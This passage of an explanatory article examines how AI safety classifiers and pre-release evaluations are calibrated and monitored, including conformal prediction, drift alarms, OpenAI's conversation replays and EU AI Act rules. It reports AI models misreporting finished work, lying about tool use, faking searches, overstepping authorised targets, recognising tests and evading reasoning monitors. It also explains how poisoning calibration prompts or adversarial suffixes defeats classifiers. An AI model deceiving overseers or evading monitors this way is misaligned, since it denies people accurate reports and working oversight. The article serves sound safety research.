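These percentages imply that the logs contained 89 self-harm items, of which the original detector caught 32 and missed 57. It also raised 74 false alarms. Zhang and Ren call the detector almost unusable because of false refusals, yet its false-positive rate was lower on the logs than on Reddit. Most of its flags were wrong because self-harm made up about half of the Reddit posts but only one in 225 of the logged items. At that prevalence, only about 20% of flags would have been correct even with the Reddit error rates. The more serious failure was the drop in the detection rate from 96% to 36%.

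The style of machine-written text was probably part of the cause. When Zhang and Ren had software paraphrase the Reddit test posts, detection fell to 70%, although some paraphrases also left out parts of the original.

To repair the detector, Zhang and Ren had people check the logged items it flagged, and added the false alarms to the training data as a third category. They don't say whether the false alarms came from outside the 20,000 test items, so the results after retraining may be inflated. The test is also easier than real traffic, because they kept only items on which all five labellers agreed.

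### Conformal calibration

Retraining comes with no promise about future errors. Conformal calibration does, and it works with any classifier. The operator picks an error rate $\varepsilon$, say 10%, and then follows these steps:

1. Collect $n$ labelled items that played no part in training.
2. Give each item the score $a_i = 1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means the classifier did badly on that item.
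3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$. Call it $q$.
4. For each new item, list every label with a probability of at least $1-q$.
5. If the list has exactly one label, act on it. If it has both labels or neither, send the item to a person.

The guarantee is that the list contains the correct label with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. This probability is the method's coverage.

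With 19 calibration items and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 18. If the 18th-lowest score is 0.6, the list includes every label with a probability of at least 0.4. A message that the classifier gives a 0.9 probability of being unsafe gets only the label "unsafe", while one with a probability of 0.55 gets both labels and goes to a person.

The $n+1$ includes the new item, which has a score even though nobody knows it yet. If the 20 items are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new item is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. Its score is therefore among the lowest 18 with a probability of 18/20, or 90%. Exchangeability holds, for example, when all the items are independent draws from the same population. The probability is the same even if the classifier is bad, but a bad classifier will send more items to people.

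The same reasoning applies to false positives. Berlin notes that a new harmless item has, on average, a $k/(n+1)$ probability of scoring at least as high as the $k$-th highest of $n$ harmless scores. With 999 harmless examples, setting the threshold at the tenth-highest score therefore gives an average false-positive rate of 1%.

### When the traffic changes

Suppose an operator calibrates a safety classifier on traffic in which one message in ten is fiction, which the classifier handles badly. Later, fiction grows to half of the traffic.

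| Type of message | Coverage | Messages at calibration | Correct label listed | Messages later | Correct label listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 95% | 900 | 855 | 500 | 475 |
| Fiction | 45% | 100 | 45 | 500 | 225 |
| All | | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 1,000 | 700 (70%) |

The error rate has tripled, although the classifier and the cut-off have not changed. The guarantee only ever covered the average, so fiction writers were already getting much worse results than the promised 90%.

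Coverage can fall below its target even when users don't change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports tests in which only the settings used to run the model differed between calibration and use. With a target of 90%, average coverage fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%.

The method does not detect when exchangeability fails, but the lists sometimes show it. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes moving classifiers from one dataset to another, after which 96% to 100% of the lists were empty. An operator could see that without any labels, but a milder change might not be visible this way.

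### Alarms for changing traffic

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that needs no labels. It compares the classifier's recent scores with a reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D = \max_x \bigl|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)\bigr|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$. If 5% of the reference scores and 40% of the recent ones are above 0.5, then $D$ is at least 0.35. To set the alarm level, Leong recorded the highest $D$ in each of 50 harmless streams and took the 97th percentile.

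The main experiment tested four classifiers on five kinds of change in the prompts, including paraphrased requests, published jailbreaks and prompts in Singlish. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. With 20 random seeds and two window sizes (100 and 200 scores), the experiment had 800 runs.

The alarm went off in all 800 runs. But in 68 runs it went off before the change, and in 45 it also went off on a paired stream with no change. Seven runs had both problems, so excluding these 106 runs leaves 694 valid detections (86.8%). The average delay with the smaller window was about 40 prompts, but it varied a good deal. For Llama Guard 3, it was 28 prompts for attacks with adversarial suffixes and 94 for Singlish.

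These delays come from streams that switched from entirely harmless to almost entirely harmful at a single prompt, a much larger change than most operators will see. In a simulation where shifted prompts made up a constant share of traffic, that share had to reach 20% before the alarm caught them at least 80% of the time. The alarm is also weak against attacks that fool the classifier, because they get scores like those of harmless prompts. In a test with 22 suffix attacks that had fooled the DeBERTa classifier, DeBERTa's own alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

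### Which classifiers recovered

After an alarm, Leong tried to restore coverage without new labels by giving more weight to the calibration items that most resembled the new traffic. The table shows coverage before and after this reweighting, against a target of 90%.

| Classifier | Before the change | Paraphrased requests | Published jailbreaks | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 82.5% → 98.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
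| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% → 37.0% | 79.0% → 81.0% | 90.0% → 90.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% → 19.0% | 54.0% → 56.0% | 63.0% → 73.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% → 19.5% | 69.0% → 76.5% | 47.0% → 53.0% |

Only DeBERTa recovered much coverage, and it didn't do so against adversarial suffixes. To calculate the weights, Leong trained a small model to tell old traffic from new using the classifier's internal representation of each text, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For the other three classifiers, this model separated the two perfectly. It classified every calibration item as completely unlike the new traffic, so all the items got the minimum weight, and equal weights change almost nothing. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised coverage on jailbreaks to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't measure whether compression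 also worked for the other kinds of change.

The calibration set contained only harmless prompts, and all the prompts after the change counted as harmful. Some of the lost coverage therefore comes from a class of prompts that was missing from the calibration set, and reweighting harmless prompts can't show how a classifier scores harmful ones. Higher coverage also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. A classifier that listed both labels every time would have 100% coverage, but it would send every prompt to a person. Leong didn't measure how many prompts the recovered classifiers sent to people, so DeBERTa may have reached 98.5% coverage by sending many of them.

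### Choosing the normal traffic

A classifier's alarm threshold depends on which harmless traffic the operator uses to set it. Leong set the threshold on harmless prompts from one dataset, then tested it on harmless traffic from five sources, including programming and creative writing. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

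Even this mixture depended partly on the classifier's own scores. Leong removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, which included 62% of the creative writing. Programming was supposed to make up 15% of the mixture but made up only 2%. An operator who filtered real traffic the same way would define "normal" as whatever the classifier already scores as safe, and would leave out many of the users whose harmless prompts it flags most often.

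False alarms also accumulate. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) found that small error rates can produce frequent alerts when a detector runs continuously over many measurements, and that detectors with stricter alarm levels often miss more real changes. If a daily check has a 1% false-alarm rate and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 97%.

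Some monitors adjust their own thresholds to keep the alarm rate constant. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that these monitors adapt to any sufficiently slow change, whether or not it is harmful. The alarm rate stays exactly on target throughout, so an operator who checks only that rate would see nothing wrong.

### Testing a repair before accepting it

An alarm can instead trigger new labelling. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) built such a system around Llama Guard 3. Probes use the classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, and the system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. If too many verdicts start to look doubtful, the system raises an alarm, gets labels for 300 fresh items and retrains the probes.

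The new probes then have to pass a test on another 300 labelled items. The share of unsafe items caught can fall by at most 5 percentage points from its level before the change, and the share of safe items blocked can rise by at most 5 points. If the probes fail, the system collects more labels, for up to four rounds in all. If they still fail, the operator has to retrain Llama Guard itself.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated attack campaigns by gradually adding a category of harm that the probes had not seen in training. The new category's share of traffic rose from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5%. By that point roughly 420 items from the new category would have arrived. There were 14 false alarms in 90 runs on clean traffic. A simpler alarm based on Llama Guard's scores also caught all 100 campaigns, slightly later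 (at 13.4%), and had no false alarms.

In a separate set of 100 episodes, 79 repairs passed the test within the label budget, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600. But the accepted probes caught more unsafe items than the old ones in only 44 of the 79, and the median gain was 1.4 points. The test requires the system to be nearly as good as it was before the campaign, and probes that have barely changed can pass it. The standard error in measuring unsafe items caught was also 3 to 7 points, about as large as the 5-point tolerance, so luck must have decided some of the results.

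Each accepted repair also changes what the system treats as normal traffic, because the new category joins the reference mixture at the share it had when the alarm went off. Sandoval and Topcu ran five series of consecutive campaigns. By the end of the longest, attack material made up more than half of "normal" traffic. Two of the series ended with a campaign that never set off the alarm. The system collects labels only after an alarm, so nobody could confirm whether those campaigns did any harm.

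These campaigns came from a dataset's categories, and no attacker adapted to the monitor. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels, so the repaired system follows the written policy as GPT-5-Nano applies it. Its labels agreed with the dataset's human labels 93% of the time.

### When the model underneath changes

Updating a model can break a probe that reads its internal representations, even if users behave exactly as before. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained toxicity classifiers on a model's internal representations and then added noise to simulate an update. AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, no better than guessing. An operator watching average confidence could easily miss the collapse, because it fell only from 85% to 73%, and the classifiers were more than 80% confident in 72% of their errors.

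The paper describes the change caused by the noise as a turn of about 1°, but noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.6, which turns a vector of length 1 by roughly 31°. Real updates also may not resemble random noise.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on actual updates. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method, did so in 43%. The information was usually still there in a different form. Mapping the new representations back onto the old ones repaired every case in a set of 111, with no new labels. Duan judged those repairs by AUROC, not at a fixed cut-off.

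*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measured the cut-off directly in 18 combinations of update and dataset. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them. In another, which involved an update to Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC hardly changed in any of these cases, and Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of them.

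An operator that has kept its harmless calibration prompts can easily recalibrate by running them through the new model and resetting the cut-off. This brought the false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine combinations tested. It doesn't need new labels, because only the prompts' scores have changed.

But anyone who can edit the stored prompts can disable the probe. With a false-positive budget of 1% and 1,000 stored prompts, the cut-off is near the tenth-highest score. Ten harmful prompts with very high scores can fill the top ten places and push the cut-off above every harmless prompt's score. After such tampering, the probe caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts.

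One method recalibrates the probe on recent traffic instead of stored prompts, keeping the share of traffic it flags the same before and after the update. The probe therefore can't flag a larger share of messages when more of them are harmful. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic at the same time as the update, the probe caught only 21% to 32% of them.

### Scores that keep their meaning

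Berlin's method for Cisco applies the same kind of reset to the whole range of scores. Cisco would run harmless examples through each new version of a detector and refit the conversion from raw to reported scores, so that a score of 0.5 still means one false alarm per 1,000 harmless items and customers can keep their settings. Jigsaw wanted the same stability for Perspective, but used a reference set that was half toxic.

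Raw scores can track false-positive rates very unevenly, which is one reason to convert them. In Berlin's test on card fraud, a raw score of 0.0207 corresponded to a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and a raw score of 0.9993 to 1 in 10,000. The rate would have stayed between those two values if a customer had moved the raw cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, though the customer might have expected a drastic change.

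The method relies on harmless traffic staying comparatively stable. The card-fraud test doesn't check this, since it used one dataset, one detector and no later version. The assumption is doubtful for chatbots. Using harmless prompts from different sources multiplied Leong's false alarms by five, and a new feature or a new group of customers could quickly change the mixture. If Cisco kept using the old harmless sample, a score of 0.5 would still correspond to one in 1,000 of the old examples, but not necessarily to one in 1,000 of the current harmless prompts.

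To check detection, Berlin recommends comparing how much each new version catches at the same false-positive rate, which again takes labelled attacks.

### Who decides after release

Recalibration can correct a bad initial choice of calibration data, but it requires a similar choice again. Someone has to label the new sample, define normal traffic, and decide how much worse a repaired classifier may perform, and they may not be the people who chose the original data. A vendor that resets its scores on its own sample of harmless messages makes the choice for all its customers. An operator that uses a language model to label the sample accepts however that model applies the policy. A team that sets an acceptance test with a 5-point tolerance accepts missing another five in every 100 harmful messages.

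The operators with the most relevant data may be unable to use it. Somebody has to read a conversation to label it, and conversations about self-harm are among the most private that people have with a chatbot. An operator may have promised not to keep them or not to let staff read them. It can ask for consent or remove identifying details first, but users who consent may differ from those who don't, and a message can be harder to judge without those details.

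The shortage is worse for rare harms. At the rate in IBM's logs, a random audit of 300 items would contain one or two about self-harm. Finding 89 required 100,000 individual judgements on 20,000 items, and even with 89, the original detector's 36% detection rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Labelling only the items that the detector flagged would have meant reading 106 items instead of 20,000, but it would have found only 32 of the 89.

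## OpenAI's evaluations built from real conversations

Before releasing a model, a developer usually reports how often it misbehaves on a set of test prompts. The result is a rate rather than a score for a single message, but the prompts still serve as a calibration set because the rate describes only the population they come from. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model had gone beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a new test, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. The test measures whether a model oversteps when given a difficult or impossible task, so neither figure shows how often the model would overstep in ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

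### Prompts chosen because they caused failures

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include results on a set named Challenging Prompts. Real users wrote these prompts, but OpenAI selected them because they had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the failure rates on this set with the rates in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. These are some of the figures for GPT-5.4:

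| Type of bad reply | Challenging Prompts | Real traffic, per 100,000 replies | Test rate ÷ real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

No single factor converts failure rates on the test into rates in real traffic. On the test, GPT-5.4 failed two and a half times as often with violence as with sexual content, but in real traffic the violent replies were only an eighth as common as the sexual ones.

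Changes in the test rate can mislead too. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on test prompts about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in real traffic fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the test rate for violent wrongdoing more than doubled while the rate in real traffic nearly halved. Prompts that one model failed on are probably a poor sample of those the next model will fail on.

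Selecting conversations by their outcome always has this effect, even when the text is genuine. OpenAI has found that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. These conversations are useful for finding problems but not for measuring how common those problems are. Challenging prompts remain useful for finding severe failures that a random sample would almost never contain, and OpenAI's October 2026 system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, still has a section on such prompts.

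### Replaying conversations with a new model

To estimate frequencies, Williams and colleagues replay ordinary conversations:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
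4. Grade every reply for each listed kind. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare.

OpenAI's evaluations used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying details. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 behaviours, ranging from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task.

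The forecast and the later measurement use the same graders, so the two rates can agree even if both are wrong. The graders flagged 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 20,000 would flag five per 100,000 even if the model never failed. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier system cards, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

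### Forecasts and results

The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates after release, again per 100,000 replies. It includes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
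| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replays correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But they predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and these became more common instead. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

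OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, in either direction. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any sensible guess would correlate strongly. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts had a correlation of about 0.87, about the same as repeating GPT-5.2's rates. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat this naive guess overall, but it didn't, though it was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours.

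It did better on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, coming closer for 8 of the 11. Developers most want to know about these behaviours, but nobody can identify them before release.

The replays look stronger than Challenging Prompts. Among changes of at least that size, the replays got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six cases Challenging Prompts missed involved extremism, where no model failed any of its test prompts, so it predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, the replays were right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7.

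OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but the paper reports two registrations and later corrections. The team first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After looking, the team found two mistakes that had made its method look better than it was. GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts appeared as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the naive guess look worse than it was, and a programming error had weakened the estimates from Challenging Prompts. Correcting the second mistake raised the p-value for beating Challenging Prompts from 0.006 to 0.047, and the paper says this result should no longer count as confirmatory.

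To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations come from the same deployment, so any gap between the replay result and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the replay setup or chance. The biggest errors were of this kind. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the replays generated replies with different software from the live service, and have since fixed that mismatch. A representative sample of conversations was therefore not enough, because the rest of the test also has to match real use.

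### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. This is a distribution shift between test and use, and it can occur even if the test covers the right topics in the right proportions. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it takes a conversation for real and in 0.1% when it takes it for a test. If it recognises 90% of test prompts, its measured rate is

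$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 1\% = 0.19\%$$

If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in use is about 0.96%, five times as high.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts into tests and real use. The table also gives the rate of "metagaming", in which the model reasons about how it will be overseen or graded.

| Source | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
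|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | Within 2.6 times the real rate |
| Conventional tests | 98.9–100% | 0.84–76.0% |

Obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py", made most of the test prompts recognisable as tests. Reweighting the prompts can't correct for this, because there are hardly any unrecognisable ones to give more weight to. Leong's reweighting failed for a similar reason when old and new traffic were completely separable.

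A model's ability to spot a test when asked doesn't prove that it acts on this unprompted, but OpenAI researchers write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In one training run, this awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

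Making an artificial test more realistic can change a model's results, but not always because the model no longer recognises the test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes tests in which one model plays a user and tries to draw another into misbehaving. In the ordinary version, the harmful purpose is usually stated openly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses from the first turn. In the realistic version, the harmful element appears as routine professional work, and Sonnet went along with the request in the scenarios where its score rose most. However, the realistic version hides the harm as well as the fact that it is a test, so either change could explain the rise.

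The choice of judge also affected the scores there. When two models judged whether Claude Opus 4.8 had misreported its work, one never gave a score above 4, while the other gave 17 transcripts a score of 5 or more.

According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The second finding is also a problem for replays, because many of their graders look for deception in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If a later model hid its intentions better, the measured rate of deception would fall even if its behaviour stayed the same.

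### Conversations missing from the sample

The replays used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and everything sent through OpenAI's coding agent Codex or through the API that other companies build on. People who opt out may well discuss more sensitive things. The forecasts also don't cover services built on the API, such as one a hospital might run for its patients.

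Agent tasks are hard to replay because an agent may take hundreds of steps that read or change files, websites and databases, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the systems' responses. In a trial on OpenAI employees' coding tasks, they gave the imitator the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. A third model was shown a real run and an imitated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the imitation 11.6% of the time when the imitator lacked these aids and 49.5% when the imitator had them. A rate of 50% would mean the third model couldn't tell the runs apart. This is good evidence that the imitations were realistic, but Williams and colleagues published only a forecast for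 the next model, GPT-5.5, without the rates that followed.

Old conversations also can't show how people will use a model's new abilities. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. In limited use, it behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing deployment evaluations "had not captured".

A failure that occurs once in ten million replies has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but a service that sent a billion replies a day would produce about a hundred such failures daily. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

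The audit for unlisted behaviours has a similar limit. It would have found calculator hacking in past conversations before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared. It found nothing new in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, and Williams and colleagues conclude that no new misbehaviour is more common than about 3 in 100,000. Their calculation assumes that the audit detects every behaviour that occurs at least ten times, but calculator hacking is their only example of it detecting one.

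One remedy is to sample suspicious conversations more heavily, then correct for the oversampling when estimating the overall failure rate. Suppose a filter marks 1% of traffic as risky, and 500,000 replays of marked conversations produce 50 failures. The failure rate among marked conversations is then 1 in 10,000, which adds one per million to the overall rate. The unmarked 99% still needs its own sample, because the filter will miss some risky conversations.

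### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Researchers led by Anthropic tried extrapolation instead in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025). A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that is refused once might get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The researchers call the chance that a given prompt produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability, which lets them rank prompts by risk even when none has yet produced a failure.

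Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the risk of the worst prompt among $n$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

for some positive constants $C$ and $k$. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten riskiest prompts in a small test set and then extend the curve. In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test and the other two from the formula:

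| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

The first two rows, written as powers of ten, have exponents of −6 and −4. Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, so the next two exponents are about −2.7 and −1.8.

To test the method, they had a Claude model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used a small set of questions to forecast how bad the worst question in a large set would be. For most of these tests they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes far less computation than sampling many replies.

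Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 questions, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all sizes and models, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the questions rather than the riskiest ten. A factor of ten is a wide margin when deciding whether to release a model, but without the forecast a developer would know only that the small test had found nothing.

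The forecast relies on later prompts coming from the same population as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test it on prompts from a different population, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Their largest prompt sets were also far smaller than the traffic of a popular chatbot. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each prompt's risk more efficiently, but its unseen prompts also come from the population it has already sampled.

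Jones and colleagues also discuss searching directly for prompts that cause failures as an alternative. Such a search can find failures too rare to matter in use, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong kinds of prompts. Extrapolation avoids the first problem, but it needs a sample of realistic prompts, and only the developer has a good one for the most widely used models.

### Who can check the sample

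When only the developer has the conversations, it also decides which weeks, products and users to include in the evaluation. OpenAI chose the exclusions, wrote the graders, made the forecasts and scored them. Publicly registering forecasts makes it harder to change them quietly later, as the amended GPT-5.4 forecasts show, but outsiders still can't draw a different sample to check whether the result holds.

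Public conversations can partly substitute for private ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed about 100,000 public conversations with five OpenAI models. The conversations came from WildChat, the collection that Anthropic used to tune its jailbreak classifiers. Although they were two to three years old, the resulting misalignment rates were within about three times the real ones on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Williams and colleagues found that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a similar rate to real use.

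Its errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely linked to agent tasks as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without that reasoning, the average error for deception and similar behaviours rose from 3.6 to 4.0 times, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

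Public data allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for artificial tests of serious misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll can't tell whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about serious misbehaviour or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failings. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

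Anyone can replay WildChat, but only OpenAI could establish how far to trust the results, because that required the private rates. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to run the same check on newer public collections that are made with users' consent and include agent tasks. A developer could also let an outside auditor choose the dates, exclusions and graders, then run the replays on its own computers and give the auditor only the totals. The auditor could do this without reading anyone's conversations, but would have to trust the developer to replay all the requested traffic.

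## European Union rules on validation data and error rates

OpenAI decided for itself which conversations to replay. Two European Union laws are relevant to such choices. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for the data behind "high-risk" AI systems, but most chatbot filters fall outside that category, and the requirements don't take effect until December 2027. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 already makes online platforms publish error rates for their automated moderation, but it lets them choose the data used to calculate those rates.

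### Which systems the AI Act covers

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product that contains it. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses. The products are those EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys.

A chatbot's safety classifier is usually not high-risk under either route, although it looks like what the Act calls a "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined that term to cover any part of a product or AI system whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A filter that blocks instructions for making weapons seems to fit this definition. But for products, a safety component is high-risk only if the product falls under the listed safety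 laws and needs a third-party conformity assessment, and a general chatbot is not such a product. A filter that stops a talking toy from giving children dangerous advice could be high-risk if the toy needs that assessment. A filter inside a high-risk system, such as a tool that interviews job applicants, would probably have to meet the high-risk requirements as part of that system.

The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The European Union blames late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. It isn't clear whether a new cut-off or calibration set would count as a significant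 change.

One new provision applies directly to safety classifiers. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the sale of AI systems that can foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The Omnibus lists content classifiers among the possible safeguards. Under it, providers are expected to keep up with the state of the art and to show that their measures prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. The Omnibus sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't specify which prompts to test. A provider could therefore present good results on published jailbreaks and leave out other attacks.

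### What the Act requires of validation data

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act distinguishes three kinds of data. Developers use training data to fit a system's "learnable parameters". They use validation data to evaluate the trained system and to tune its "non-learnable parameters" and its learning process. The validation set can be separate from the training set or part of it. Developers use testing data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market.

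A calibration set used to choose a cut-off fits the definition of validation data, because training doesn't set the cut-off. A set used to choose a temperature is harder to classify, because the developer fits the temperature to labelled examples much as training fits the rest of the model. The classification makes little practical difference, because the Commission's *Article 10* sets the same requirements for training, validation and testing data. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends the system to work.

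Providers have to manage the data in ways that suit the system's purpose. Among other things, they must:

- formulate their assumptions about what the data measure and represent,
- assess whether they have enough suitable data,
- look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination,
- identify gaps in the data and how to fill them.

If these rules had applied to Google's cyber probes, Google would have had to consider whether deliberately omitting long inputs from the validation data left a gap.

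Checking for bias can require sensitive information, such as users' ethnicity or health, which EU privacy law normally restricts. The Omnibus lets providers of any AI system use such data to detect and correct serious biases, including biases in chatbot filters. They can do this only when other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Providers aren't required to use this option for systems that are not high-risk.

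### Representative of whom

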